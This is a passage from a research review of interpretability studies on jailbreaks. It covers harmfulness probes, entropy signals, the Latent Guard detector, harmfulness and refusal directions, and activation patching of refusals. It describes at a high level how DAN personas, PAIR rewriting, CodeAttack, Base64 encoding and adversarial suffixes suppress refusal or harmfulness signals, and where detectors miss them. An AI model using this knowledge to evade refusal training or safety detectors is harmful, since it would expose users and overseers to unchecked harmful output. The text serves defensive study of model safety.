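In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes detect harmfulness or only wording. They trained probes on the last layer of several Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using common sets of harmful and harmless requests, and got accuracies above 98% on held-out prompts from the same sets. A Naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases in the text, scored between 84% and 100%.

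GPT-4o then rewrote the harmful requests to be harmless while keeping their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". In one typical case, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had classified 99.5% of the original test prompts correctly classified only 20.6% of the rewritten requests as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased these harmless requests to remove their original structure, accuracy rose to 96%. The probe had evidently learned the phrasing of the harmful set.

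Alarming words also caused false positives in the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing them, such as one about how to kill a Python process. The probes also often missed harmful requests from unfamiliar datasets. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on harmful examples from one benchmark, flagged only 29% of the requests in another, HarmBench.

These failures don't prove that the hidden states lack information about harm. A probe learns whatever most easily separates its training examples, and if phrasing is enough to separate them, it need not learn anything else. Training examples with matched phrasing might produce a very different probe from the same states.

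### Uncertainty across the prompt

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, use the logit lens without looking at which words it favours. They decode every token position in the prompt and measure how uncertain the prediction is there, using entropy:

H = −Σ p × log p

The sum runs over all words in the vocabulary. Entropy is low when one word has most of the probability and high when many words share it. Each layer gives a sequence of entropies, one per token. Nikolenko and colleagues ask whether the shape of this sequence distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones.

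The experiments covered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7B at eight depths each. Some measures, such as the prompt's mean entropy, ignore token order. Others track whether entropy rises or falls along the prompt. "Monotonicity" is the share of token-to-token steps in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts for that model, which is down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma. Kendall's tau compares entropy at every pair of positions and runs from −1, if entropy always falls, to +1, if it always rises.

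They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Below 0.5, harmless prompts tend to get the higher scores.

Monotonicity at layer 22 of Llama reached a mean AUROC of 0.941 across six pairs of harmful and harmless datasets. Qwen had the same mean at layer 25, and Gemma reached 0.759 at layer 19. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal is concentrated in the middle of the network and weakens at the last layer. The layer-by-layer AUROC values for Llama are less tidy:

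| Layer | Monotonicity | Kendall's tau | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.577 | 0.593 | 0.595 |
| 4 | 0.931 | 0.604 | 0.687 |
| 8 | 0.936 | 0.622 | 0.768 |
| 13 | 0.926 | 0.600 | 0.725 |
| 17 | 0.936 | 0.651 | 0.604 |
| 22 | 0.941 | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| 26 | 0.947 | 0.842 | 0.738 |
| 31 | 0.865 | 0.724 | 0.912 |

Kendall's tau peaks fairly late and then drops, but monotonicity is almost flat from layer 4 to layer 26, and mean entropy separates the prompts best at the last layer. So the last layer still contains plenty of information that distinguishes the two groups, and where the signal seems to peak depends on which summary statistic is used.

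The most important result comes from a control in which Nikolenko and colleagues used different harmless prompts, taken from JailbreakBench. The mean AUROC for monotonicity fell from 0.941 to 0.348 on Llama, from 0.941 to 0.347 on Qwen and from 0.759 to 0.436 on Gemma. They conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is put together rather than whether its meaning is harmful.

They describe the JailbreakBench prompts as "adversarially crafted" to resemble harmful content, but the examples they print are short, plain requests on sensitive subjects, without the elaborate wrapper of a jailbreak. One asks how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. Another asks for an email that prompts a user for login credentials, which is arguably harmful.

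An AUROC of 0.348 is also worse than chance, so the harmless prompts showed the supposedly harmful pattern more strongly than the harmful ones. Prompt length is one possible reason. If uncertainty falls quickly as the first words supply context and then levels off, a short prompt would show a steadier fall than a long one. Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge that length affects entropy but leave a comparison with simple length and vocabulary baselines to future work.

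The study reveals little about how jailbreaks work, although its subtitle refers to detecting them. Its harmful prompts are mostly plain requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and Nikolenko and colleagues didn't check whether the models answered them. The Llama and Gemma versions are base models, which have no refusal training for an attack to overcome.

The tuned lens paper reports an earlier experiment of this type in which the manipulation worked. Belrose and colleagues gave a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added instruction to give a particular wrong answer. They tried to detect the instruction by looking for unusual changes in the decoded answers from layer to layer. This method was perfect or nearly perfect on five tasks, but so was a baseline that used the hidden state of one middle layer. They did not test an equally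 odd but harmless instruction, so the detector may have responded to odd text in general.

### A trace of what?

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) studied prompts with jailbreak wrappers, using a public collection of prompts labelled as jailbreak or benign. The jailbreaks are mostly personas, role-play and explicit instructions to ignore safety rules, and the collection contains no adversarial suffixes.

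For each layer, Kadali and Papalexakis stack the hidden states of all prompts into a three-dimensional array, whose dimensions are prompts, token positions and the numbers in each hidden state. They use CP decomposition to approximate this array as a sum of 20 simple patterns. Each prompt then has 20 numbers, one for how strongly it shows each pattern, and a small classifier uses them to predict whether the prompt is a jailbreak. They do the same with the outputs of the attention part of each layer.

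The classifiers achieved high F1 scores, a measure that combines the share of jailbreaks found with the share of flagged prompts that were jailbreaks. They reliably separated jailbreaks from benign prompts even in early layers. This pattern held across eight models, including base models, chat models, one "abliterated" model (a chat model with its refusal behaviour removed) and Mamba, which isn't a transformer.

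Kadali and Papalexakis take this consistency as evidence that adversarial intent leaves a stable signature, but we would also expect it if the classifiers were recognising the jailbreak wrapper. A base model has no safety training, so a signature that appears as clearly there as in a chat model can't be specific to defeating that training. The paper reports no controls for prompt length, style or vocabulary, and no test of harmless requests inside a jailbreak wrapper. Length may even affect the 20 numbers directly, because prompts of different lengths have to fit into one array. Kadali and Papalexakis also caution that high separability doesn't show that a layer causes the jailbreak.

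For each new prompt, one intervention estimates the probability of a jailbreak at every layer of an abliterated Llama-3.1-8B and skips the layers where that probability exceeds 0.7. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, and 94 of 100 benign prompts still got a normal answer. Skipping only the attention part of the selected layers stopped 61 jailbreaks and preserved normal answers to 92 benign prompts.

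This doesn't answer the objection either. Truncated, repetitive or incoherent text counted as a successful defence on jailbreaks, and removing enough layers from any model will produce such text. The results on benign prompts don't rule this out, because the classifier chooses which layers to skip and would skip few if it rarely mistook a benign prompt for a jailbreak. A better control would skip the same layers on a harmless request in the same jailbreak wrapper, and the same number of randomly chosen layers on the jailbreak itself. If the model answered the harmless request normally while the jailbreak failed, and random skipping had less effect, there would be stronger evidence that the selected layers play a specific role.

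### A fairer test

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) come closer to a fair comparison in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*. They applied 35 attack methods to the same 300 harmful requests, then trained probes on the hidden state at the last prompt position to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. Both classes therefore contained harmful requests in jailbreak prompts. The probes were more than 80% accurate on three of the five models and at least 70% accurate on the other two.

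A probe that predicts whether a jailbreak will succeed may still only be recognising the attack, because some attacks succeed far more often than others. If a training set contains one attack that works 90% of the time and another that works 10% of the time, a probe that only recognises the attack can predict the outcome correctly in 90% of cases, without any information about why a particular attempt worked. Such a probe should fail on a new attack, and many of Kirch and colleagues' probes did. When they held out each of the ten most successful attacks in turn, mean accuracy was usually below 70%, and many individual probes did worse than guessing. They conclude that different attacks work through different features of the prompt. That is possible, but probes that had only learned to recognise attacks would give the same result.

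To remove this confound, successful and failed attempts should share both the request and the attack, as LED's 50 edited pairs do. The two prompts must still differ slightly, because identical prompts would produce identical hidden states, so a study would need many pairs with varied edits. It would also need harmless requests on the same topic, with and without the same wrapper. The following table shows how to tell from the results what a probe detects, assuming that the model still represents the request as harmful during a jailbreak.

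| Prompt | Probe for the wrapper | Probe for harmfulness | Probe for a coming refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request, refused | no | yes | yes |
| Harmful request in wrapper, refused | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmful request in wrapper, answered | yes | yes | no |
| Harmless request in wrapper, answered | yes | no | no |
| Plain harmless request, answered | no | no | no |

Most of the studies above compare only two kinds of prompt. If a researcher uses only the prompts in the third and last rows, a probe for the wrapper and a probe for harmfulness produce the same outputs. The researcher should also test the probe on attacks and topics absent from its training data, and compare it with a classifier given only the prompt's length and words. The same five prompts could be used to test a lens, by measuring the margin between refusal and compliance instead of the probe's output.

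Even a probe that passes all of these checks shows only that the information is present, so the last step is to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes. Kirch and colleagues shifted a middle layer's hidden states in the direction that their probes associated with success or failure. Their strongest interventions nearly doubled the rate at which models complied with harmful requests, and shifts in the other direction reduced it. This is evidence that what the probes found affects the answer. However, they shifted the states at every token of the prompt and the answer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the state from which the model predicts its first word.

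To test a decoded refusal, a researcher could erase the component that favours "Sorry" from layer 20 of a jailbroken run and let the remaining layers recompute. If this lowered the final margin no more than erasing a random component of the same size, the decoded word would have had no special role in the later computation. Copying in the whole layer 20 state from the matched refused prompt would then test whether that layer contains something else that can restore the refusal.

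## Does a jailbroken model still register that the request is harmful?

A jailbroken model might answer a harmful request because its hidden states no longer carry the information that the request is harmful, or because they still carry it but the model fails to turn it into a refusal. In the second case, the jailbreak has left part of the computation behind a refusal intact. That would support the general idea behind LED, although the surviving part need not be the refusal words that the logit lens decodes.

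### Classifiers in the early layers

Zhou and colleagues argue that a jailbroken model retains the information that a request is harmful. Their evidence is the accuracy of the simple classifiers, which was little better than guessing before the first layer, almost 80% right after it, and over 95% within the first few layers.

The poor start is expected because every prompt ends in the same template token, so information about harm has to come from earlier positions. It evidently arrives quickly.

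The classifiers were about as accurate on base models, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn to distinguish harmful requests during pre-training. Base models haven't been trained to refuse, so the classifiers can't have been detecting a coming refusal. They could still have been detecting differences in phrasing or source between the two sets of questions.

When jailbreaks were added as a third class, the linear classifier labelled at least 97% of prompts correctly by layer 5 in all ten models. Zhou and colleagues infer that jailbreaks are unlikely to evade the concepts a model learned in pre-training.

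A classifier that can pick out jailbreaks from a model's hidden states doesn't show that the model registers them as harmful, because it may be detecting some other feature. Suppose a hidden state has only two components, one for harmfulness and one for unusual wording. Plain harmful prompts sit at (1, 0), harmless ones at (−1, 0) and jailbreaks at (−1, 5). A classifier can separate all three groups perfectly, even though the jailbreaks have the same harmfulness value as the harmless prompts. A more informative test would be to train a classifier only on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then check which side of its boundary the jailbreaks fall on.

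These attacks rarely succeeded on the Llama chat models, so those models refused almost all the prompts in their jailbreak class. Vicuna-7B is more relevant because most attacks succeeded on it. Its classifier reached 97% accuracy by layer 2, but the problem with the three classes remains.

### Two places to look

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, by Zhao and colleagues (not the group behind LED), comes closer to the more informative test. Models refuse less often when a prompt lacks its post-instruction tokens. Zhao and colleagues therefore hypothesise that the hidden state at the end of the user's text mainly represents harmfulness and the state at the last prompt position mainly represents refusal.

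To test this, they averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that the model refused and, separately, of harmless requests that it accepted. This gave two centres for each layer and token position. They then scored other prompts by which centre they were closer to:

*s* = cos(hidden state, refused-harmful centre) − cos(hidden state, accepted-harmless centre)

If the two cosines are 0.80 and 0.74, for example, *s* is +0.06, and the prompt counts as closer to the refused harmful requests.

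The two groups behind the centres differ in both harmfulness and outcome, so a positive score could reflect either. The informative cases are requests where the two come apart. Zhao and colleagues found the following average pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct:

| Request | Closer centre at the end of the user's text | Closer centre at the last prompt position |
|---|---|---|
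| Harmful but accepted | refused harmful | accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | accepted harmless | refused harmful |

At the last prompt position, the pattern starts in the early layers of Llama-3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama-2. Zhao and colleagues also checked the two tokens before the end of the user's text and every template token after it. The end of the user's text was the only position where both kinds of request grouped by harmfulness in all three models.

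The harmless requests that models refused came from XSTest, a set of safe questions with alarming words. One example is how to "strangle options" to make money, which is a question about finance. These requests score as harmless at the end of the user's text, although Wang and colleagues' probes often flagged such questions. However, Zhao and colleagues included other XSTest questions in the harmless centre, which may have made alarming words less likely to cause a request to score as harmful.

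The row for harmful requests is less reliable. With the full template, the models refused nearly everything in the two main sources of harmful requests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench. To get enough accepted requests, Zhao and colleagues added some from SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories, including some that models often answer. For the measurement at the end of the user's text, they could more easily find accepted requests in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, because models accept more of them without the post-instruction tokens. The two columns therefore seem to be based on partly different requests. If the SORRY-Bench requests are milder, they might be closer to the harmless centre at either position.

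The last prompt position always holds the same template token, but the user's text can end in a question mark, a noun or gibberish, and this partly affects the hidden state there. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) examined harmfulness directions in 75 training runs and found that in 71 of them the text's last token explained how far a prompt lay along the direction. After a correction for that token, the ordering of prompts along the direction was still fairly similar across models trained on the same kind of data, with a mean correlation of 0.74 across 21 kinds of data. So some signal remains, but punctuation can change a raw score taken at the end of the user's text.

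### Separating the two directions

Zhao and colleagues subtract one centre from the other to get a direction. They call it the harmfulness direction when they compute it at the end of the user's text, and the refusal direction when they compute it at the last prompt position. Both directions come mainly from the same two groups of requests, so further evidence is needed to show that one represents harmfulness and the other refusal.

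In Llama-2, the average cosine between the two directions is about 0.1, so the component of one along the other accounts for only about 1% of its squared length. For comparison, the hidden states of new requests have an average cosine with the refusal direction of 0.57 when the model refuses them and −0.14 when it accepts them.

An average over layers can hide differences between them, though. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured the same similarity in Llama-3.1-8B and found that it peaks around layer 12, where the two directions are closely aligned, and falls through layers 20 to 28. A jailbreak that reduces the activation along one direction at layer 12 will tend to reduce it along the other, so the late layers give a better chance of measuring the two separately.

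Steering a model by adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to its hidden states affects its answer. Zhao and colleagues made Llama-3 refuse 94% of harmless requests by adding the harmfulness direction at layer 9, and 100% by adding the refusal direction at layer 11. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama-2 and Qwen2. They suggest that a model uses harmfulness as a reason to refuse, but that this isn't always enough to make it refuse.

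Either direction can cause a refusal, so this experiment can't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which the two directions should have opposite effects. After the request, they added a question, such as whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A direction that makes a harmless request seem harmful should change the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while one that only makes negative replies more likely should leave it at "No".

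In Qwen2, the typical results were:

| Request | Change to the hidden states | Usual answer | Answer after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | add harmfulness direction | No | Certainly |
| Harmless | add refusal direction | No | No |
| Harmless | subtract refusal direction | No | Certainly |
| Harmful | subtract harmfulness direction | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | subtract refusal direction | Certainly | Certainly |

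The third row is the most informative about refusal. If the refusal direction represented harmfulness, subtracting it from a harmless request should make "No" more likely. Instead, the model tends to answer "Certainly", which suggests that the change makes it more likely to agree without altering its assessment of the request. The second row is weaker evidence, because an intervention that did nothing would also leave the answer at "No".

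The harmfulness direction pushes the model towards answering "yes", but it also makes the model refuse ordinary requests. A representation of harmfulness explains both effects, whereas a direction for saying yes would explain only the first.

The comparison has a flaw, which Zhao and colleagues describe in an appendix. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but the refusal direction to every token of the prompt, including the template, so the experiments differ in where they intervene as well as in which direction they use. When they added the refusal direction only to the tokens before the question, which include the request, it had almost no effect on the answer about harm. This result still supports their conclusion. They also had to adapt the wording of the question to each model, because some of these small models ignored it and answered the request.

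The inversion task therefore gives fairly good evidence that these models represent harmfulness and refusal partly separately. But the task used plain requests, not jailbreaks. A high harmfulness score under a jailbreak doesn't by itself show that the model can still use the information that the request is harmful. Adding the inversion task's question to successful jailbreaks would test this more directly.

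Zhao and colleagues also found that Qwen2 represents different categories of harm along partly different directions. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other categories, while the refusal direction for that category averaged 0.89 with the other refusal directions. Subtracting the category's own harmfulness direction made the model answer "No" to all harmful test requests about hate, harassment and violence, compared with 32% when subtracting the direction for political campaigning and 52% when subtracting an average over all categories. A jailbroken request could therefore score low on harmfulness because the examples used to calculate the direction did not include its type of harm, even if the attack had changed nothing.

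### What different attacks suppress

To apply this to jailbreaks, Zhao and colleagues average *s* over all layers. They call the average the model's "belief of harmfulness" when it is measured at the end of the user's text, and its "belief of refusal" at the last prompt position. Both are differences between cosine similarities, and the calculation doesn't require the model to hold a belief in the everyday sense.

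In jailbreak tests, adversarial suffixes and role-play templates generally produced negative refusal scores, while harmfulness scores often remained positive. With persuasive rewording, the harmfulness score was sometimes negative, which means the prompt looked more like a harmless request than a harmful one.

The suffix result is informative because the score comes from the hidden state at the suffix's last token. A suffix can't affect the hidden states at the request's tokens, but the state at its last token could have lost the information that the request was harmful. In most cases, that state still contained the information.

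When a persuasion jailbreak gets a low harmfulness score, the model may have registered the request correctly, because the rewording can change what the user is asking for. In one of the paper's examples, a request for a plan to break into a government database becomes a long passage about hypothetical exercises, prevention and education. Some requests reworded this way really are less harmful, and the attacker's purpose may no longer be clear from the text.

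Chua and colleagues found a similar division with newer models and different attacks. They measured both directions at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, on successful jailbreaks:

- **DAN**, which gives the model an unrestricted persona, suppressed the refusal direction but left harmfulness active.
- **PAIR**, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, suppressed harmfulness but left refusal active.
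- **CodeAttack**, which hides the request in a programming task, suppressed both.

DAN works like Zhao and colleagues' templates, and PAIR lowers the harmfulness signal, as persuasion sometimes does. CodeAttack goes further and makes the prompt resemble a harmless one along both directions, although the harmfulness signal can return while the model writes its answer.

The PAIR result is odd because the model complied even though its hidden state pointed towards refusal. Chua and colleagues state that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model processes the prompt, but in their plot PAIR does not. One possible reason is that they calculated the directions from AdvBench requests and ordinary chat prompts, which differ in style as well as harmfulness, so the refusal direction may partly measure how much a prompt resembles AdvBench. At a minimum, the result shows that a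 position along this direction at one late layer doesn't determine whether the model complies.

### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues also turned the harmfulness score into a detector, Latent Guard. It flags a prompt if *s*, averaged over all layers at the end of the user's text, is above zero. They calculated the centres from only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The score is available before the model begins its answer and doesn't require a separate guard model.

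Its results give a clearer picture of how often harmfulness survives. The first three rows of this table cover prompts that successfully jailbroke the model in question:

| Prompts | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix, flagged as harmful | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Persuasion, flagged as harmful | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Template, flagged as harmful | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
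| Plain harmful but accepted, flagged as harmful | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Harmless but refused, classed as harmless | 100% | 78.5% | 91.6% |

In all three models, the results for suffix attacks are consistent with the claim that the harmfulness signal survives a jailbreak. The results for template attacks are also consistent with it in the two Llama models, but in Qwen2 almost half of the successful template attacks score as harmless. Persuasion doesn't reliably remove the signal either, since Latent Guard flags most persuasive jailbreaks on Llama-3 and Qwen2. The signal survives persuasion more often than templates in Qwen2, but less often in the other two models. Whether it survives evidently depends on both the model and the type of attack.

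Some of the misses may come from the detector rather than the attacks. Even without a jailbreak, Latent Guard misses about 41% of the harmful requests that Llama-3 accepts and 45% of those that Qwen2 accepts. The figure for templates in Qwen2 therefore isn't strong evidence that templates suppress the model's representation of harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that zero may not be the right threshold.

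A high detection rate does not always show that the model has registered harm, either. Zhao and colleagues tested Latent Guard on ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations that differ from its examples. The Llama-2 version flagged 72.7% of the unsafe conversations, but also 64.7% of the safe ones. If it tends to flag any unfamiliar text, it would flag elaborate role-play templates whatever request they contained. The Llama-3 version flagged only 31.7% of the unsafe conversations and 16.5% of the safe ones, so its 100% detection rate for templates is stronger evidence that the model registered harm. Testing harmless requests in the same templates would help show whether each version is responding to the harm or to the template.

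Unfamiliar types of harm also cause misses. On a test set from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version flagged 20% to 51% of harmful texts, depending on the category. After Zhao and colleagues added a small number of examples (such as 50) from the relevant category, it flagged 83% to 95%. This suggests that the hidden states contained much of the missing information and that the original centres were a poor way to extract it.

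Because Latent Guard averages *s* over layers, its detection rates show that a prompt resembles harmful requests on average, but not that it does so in every layer. For example, suppose *s* is +0.05 in the first 20 layers of a 32-layer model and −0.05 in the last 12. The average is about +0.013, so Latent Guard flags the prompt even though it looks harmless throughout the last 12 layers.

### A shared mechanism?

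In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) found that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce how harmful a prompt appears in the hidden states, and suggested that many attacks might work this way. They describe an earlier study by Zou and colleagues in which Vicuna still distinguished harmful from harmless instructions under effective jailbreaks, but that study covered only two types of jailbreak. Ball and colleagues tested 25 types with 352 harmful requests on Qwen1.5 14B Chat, MPT 7B Chat and two sizes of Vicuna.

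They first calculated a "jailbreak vector" for each effective type of jailbreak. This is the average change in a middle layer's hidden state (layer 16 in the 7-billion-parameter models, layer 20 in the larger ones) when they add the jailbreak to a request. Most pairs of vectors had a cosine similarity between about 0.4 and 0.6, even though the jailbreaks ranged from role-play to unreadable suffixes.

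Ball and colleagues then took jailbreaks that had succeeded and subtracted one type's vector from the hidden states at every token. This made most of the attacks fail, including those of other types. For each vector, an average of at most 14% of the attacks still succeeded, and none did with the vector from GCG suffixes on the three models where they tested it. When they subtracted a random vector of the same size, 57% to 71% still succeeded, and some of the failures it caused were broken or irrelevant answers.

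This is good evidence that different jailbreaks have something in common inside the model, but it doesn't identify what that is. Every jailbreak vector comes from comparing a prompt that the model tends to answer with one that it tends to refuse, so all of them should contain a component that points away from refusal. Subtracting any of them would then restore refusals, even if only some of the attacks had hidden the harm from the model. Ball and colleagues note that a shared component fits Arditi and colleagues' finding that a single direction controls refusal.

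Ball and colleagues measured harmfulness separately. They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one, keeping most of its words and sentence structure. They averaged the differences between a model's hidden states for the two versions to get a harmfulness vector, then measured how closely the hidden states in successful jailbreaks aligned with it. In most of the models, effective jailbreaks lowered this alignment. The matched wording is an advantage over Zhao and colleagues' method, whose harmful and harmless requests came mostly from different datasets.

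However, Ball and colleagues found no clear relationship between the size of the reduction in harmfulness and how often a type of jailbreak succeeded. If the reduction were the main cause of success, we would expect such a relationship, unless a small reduction was already enough. The published version of the paper (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) keeps both the suggestion of a shared mechanism and the harmfulness finding.

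### Does the last position reflect harm or acceptance?

The two papers use almost the same name for different tokens. Zhao and colleagues define the last token of the instruction as the last token the user wrote, while Ball and colleagues use the "end of instruction" tag, a template token that comes after the user's text. According to Zhao and colleagues, hidden states there mainly reflect whether the model will refuse.

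Ball and colleagues' harmfulness vector may measure refusal rather than harmfulness. They built it from requests that the models would mostly refuse and requests that they would mostly accept, then applied it to jailbreaks selected because they had succeeded. If the vector measures refusal, successful jailbreaks have to score lower than refused requests, whether or not the model registers the harm. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about earlier studies in general, arguing that jailbroken and harmless prompts may look alike at the last prompt position simply because the model accepts both.

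This is a convincing objection to the measurement. The inversion task shows that directions from the two positions have different effects, so we can't simply use the direction at the template as a measure of harmfulness. Ball and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated their analysis with a vector averaged over all the tokens of the instruction. Averaging reduces the influence of the tag, but it mixes many positions, and Zhao and colleagues found a clear harmfulness pattern at only one of the positions they examined.

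One of Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggests that the last prompt position reflects more than the model's decision to accept or refuse. They fine-tuned models on up to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers until the models accepted new harmful requests too. They then compared the models' internal states at that position for harmful and harmless requests. If those states reflected only acceptance, they should not have differed between the groups, since the models now accepted both. Yet adding the average difference to the states for harmless requests still made the models refuse. The position retained some trace of harmfulness, or of a refusal that no longer determined the answer.

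The objection also doesn't show that harmfulness survived in Ball and colleagues' experiments. The two studies share no models, and Ball and colleagues tested many more types of attack. Zhao and colleagues' persuasion results and Chua and colleagues' results for PAIR and CodeAttack were all measured at the end of the user's text, and all include reductions in harmfulness. So some attacks do seem to hide the harm, but Ball and colleagues' measurement isn't good evidence that effective jailbreaks generally do. Repeating that measurement at the end of the user's text, with the same 25 attack types and matched requests, would be a much better test.

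### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The two patterns resemble an older distinction from *Jailbroken*, in which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attack can make these aims conflict. For instance, an attacker might tell the model to begin its response with an agreeable phrase. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions.

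The other is mismatched generalisation, where a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training didn't cover. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of jailbreaks, gives the example of requests in Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and symbols. A model may have learned to read Base64 in pre-training, but its safety training may have included few or no examples of refusing harmful requests written in it.

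Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation may not each correspond to a single internal pattern, though two attacks seem to fit that account. With DAN, the model seems to register the harm while another aim overrides the refusal, as would happen under competing objectives. CodeAttack seems to prevent the model from registering the harm at all, which would fit mismatched generalisation.

Other attacks don't fit this scheme. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classifies claims of an educational or research purpose as competing objectives, because they appeal to the aim of being helpful. Zhao and colleagues' persuasion prompts use such claims, yet of their three attack types, persuasion can most clearly make a request score as harmless. Ball and colleagues give GCG suffixes as an example of mismatched generalisation, but Latent Guard still flags at least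 91% of successful suffix attacks.

Safety training can fail to generalise in at least two ways. A model might not recognise an unusual request as harmful, or it might recognise the harm but have learned to refuse only requests in a familiar form. Only the first failure removes the harmfulness signal. When a jailbreak exploits competing objectives, a persuasive justification may outweigh the model's reasons to refuse, but it may also change how the model interprets the request.

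Wei and colleagues categorize attacks by how training leaves a model vulnerable, so their categories don't necessarily predict which internal signal an attack suppresses. Ball and colleagues' jailbreak vectors transfer between attacks in both categories. We would expect this if the attacks differ in whether the model registers the harm but all weaken the same refusal signal.

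## At which layers and tokens is the refusal lost?

A jailbroken model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. In those cases, the refusal must get lost somewhere between the tokens of the request and the first word of the answer. To find where, researchers change hidden states and see how the answer changes. The most direct way to do this is activation patching.

### Activation patching, step by step

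Activation patching needs two prompts that get different responses, such as one the model refuses and one it answers. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the refused prompt and save its hidden state at every layer and token position.
2. Run the model on the answered prompt, but overwrite the hidden state at one layer and position with the saved state from the matching place.
3. Let the remaining layers recompute everything that depends on the changed state.
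4. Check whether the model now refuses.
5. Repeat for every combination of layer and position.

The result shows where the copied state is enough to cause a refusal, but not whether the model needs that state to refuse. Suppose the states at two tokens each carry enough information for a refusal. Copying either one into the answered run makes the model refuse, but overwriting only one of them in the refused run doesn't stop the refusal, because the other is still intact. To find out which states the model needs, a researcher has to copy in the opposite direction, from the answered run to the refused one.

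The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of direction. Comparing a plain harmful prompt with a harmless one shows where a refusal normally arises. Finding where an attack removes the refusal requires at least one run with a successful jailbreak.

### From the harmful word to the end of the prompt

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, made such a map for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Their main example pairs "How to make a bomb?" with "How to make a cake?" They copied hidden states from the bomb run into the cake run, three consecutive layers at a time, and measured how likely the opening "I'm sorry" became. They also recorded whether the model wrote a full refusal, because a patched model sometimes followed "I'm" with "happy".

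Copying states at the words "How to make a" had no effect, since the two prompts, and therefore the states, are identical there. Copying the state at the word "bomb" caused refusals from the early layers on. This is also expected, because copying the state before the first layer amounts to replacing "cake" with "bomb".

The question mark is more informative because both prompts contain it. Copying its early-layer states had almost no effect, but copying its middle-layer states had the strongest effect in the map. Attention must therefore have moved information from "bomb" to the question mark by the middle layers. The effect weakened at the tokens after the question mark and partly returned at the last prompt position.

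Hu and colleagues found the same pattern across 40 pairs of prompts, which they lined up by the position of the harmful word. The further a token was from that word, the deeper the layers where copying its state caused refusals. They call this path through layers and tokens the refusal trajectory.

A larger test with 160 pairs compared the token right after the harmful word with the last prompt position. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, copying three layers at the token after the harmful word produced refusals in more than 60% of pairs at best, compared with about 30% at the last position. When six neighbouring tokens were copied at once, the last position produced slightly more refusals. The paper attributes this to the short test prompts, in which a six-token window at the end often includes the token after the harmful word.

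Hu and colleagues conclude that the model forms its refusal just after the harmful word and that the last position holds only a weakened version. Two features of the experiment make this conclusion less certain.

The hidden state copied at the question mark might carry a decision to refuse, or only the information that the request is about a bomb, which later layers could use to reach that decision. Copying the whole state can't distinguish these possibilities, so a better test would be to copy only its component along the refusal direction.

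The comparison may also be biased against the last prompt position. After the last layer, the state there completely determines the first word of the answer, so copying it must reproduce the first word of the refusal. But the rest of the prompt is still about a cake, and a patch in the last few layers has almost no way to influence the second word except through the first. The "I'm happy" answers are what we would expect from this. A test that requires a full refusal therefore favours tokens whose copied states the model can keep attending to as it generates the answer.

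### What a suffix cannot reach

All of this tracing used plain prompts, so it shows how a refusal normally forms, not how a jailbreak prevents it. Causal masking partly answers this for adversarial suffixes, because a suffix placed after the request can't change the states at the request's tokens in any layer. If Hu and colleagues had copied those states from a run with a suffix, the patches and the resulting refusals would have been the same.

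This guarantee covers only the request's own tokens, and the strongest effect in the tracing was at the token after the harmful word. In "How to make a bomb?" that token is the question mark, which belongs to the request. If the request ended with "bomb" and no punctuation, the next token would be the first one of the suffix, which the attacker chooses. Intact states also can't affect the response unless later positions attend to them.

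The guarantee does not cover role-play templates placed before the request. It also does not cover attacks such as PAIR or persuasion, which rewrite the request and so remove its original tokens. Hu and colleagues add that a request in Base64 may never start the trajectory if the model fails to decode it. Experiments are needed to determine whether the trajectory survives attacks like these.

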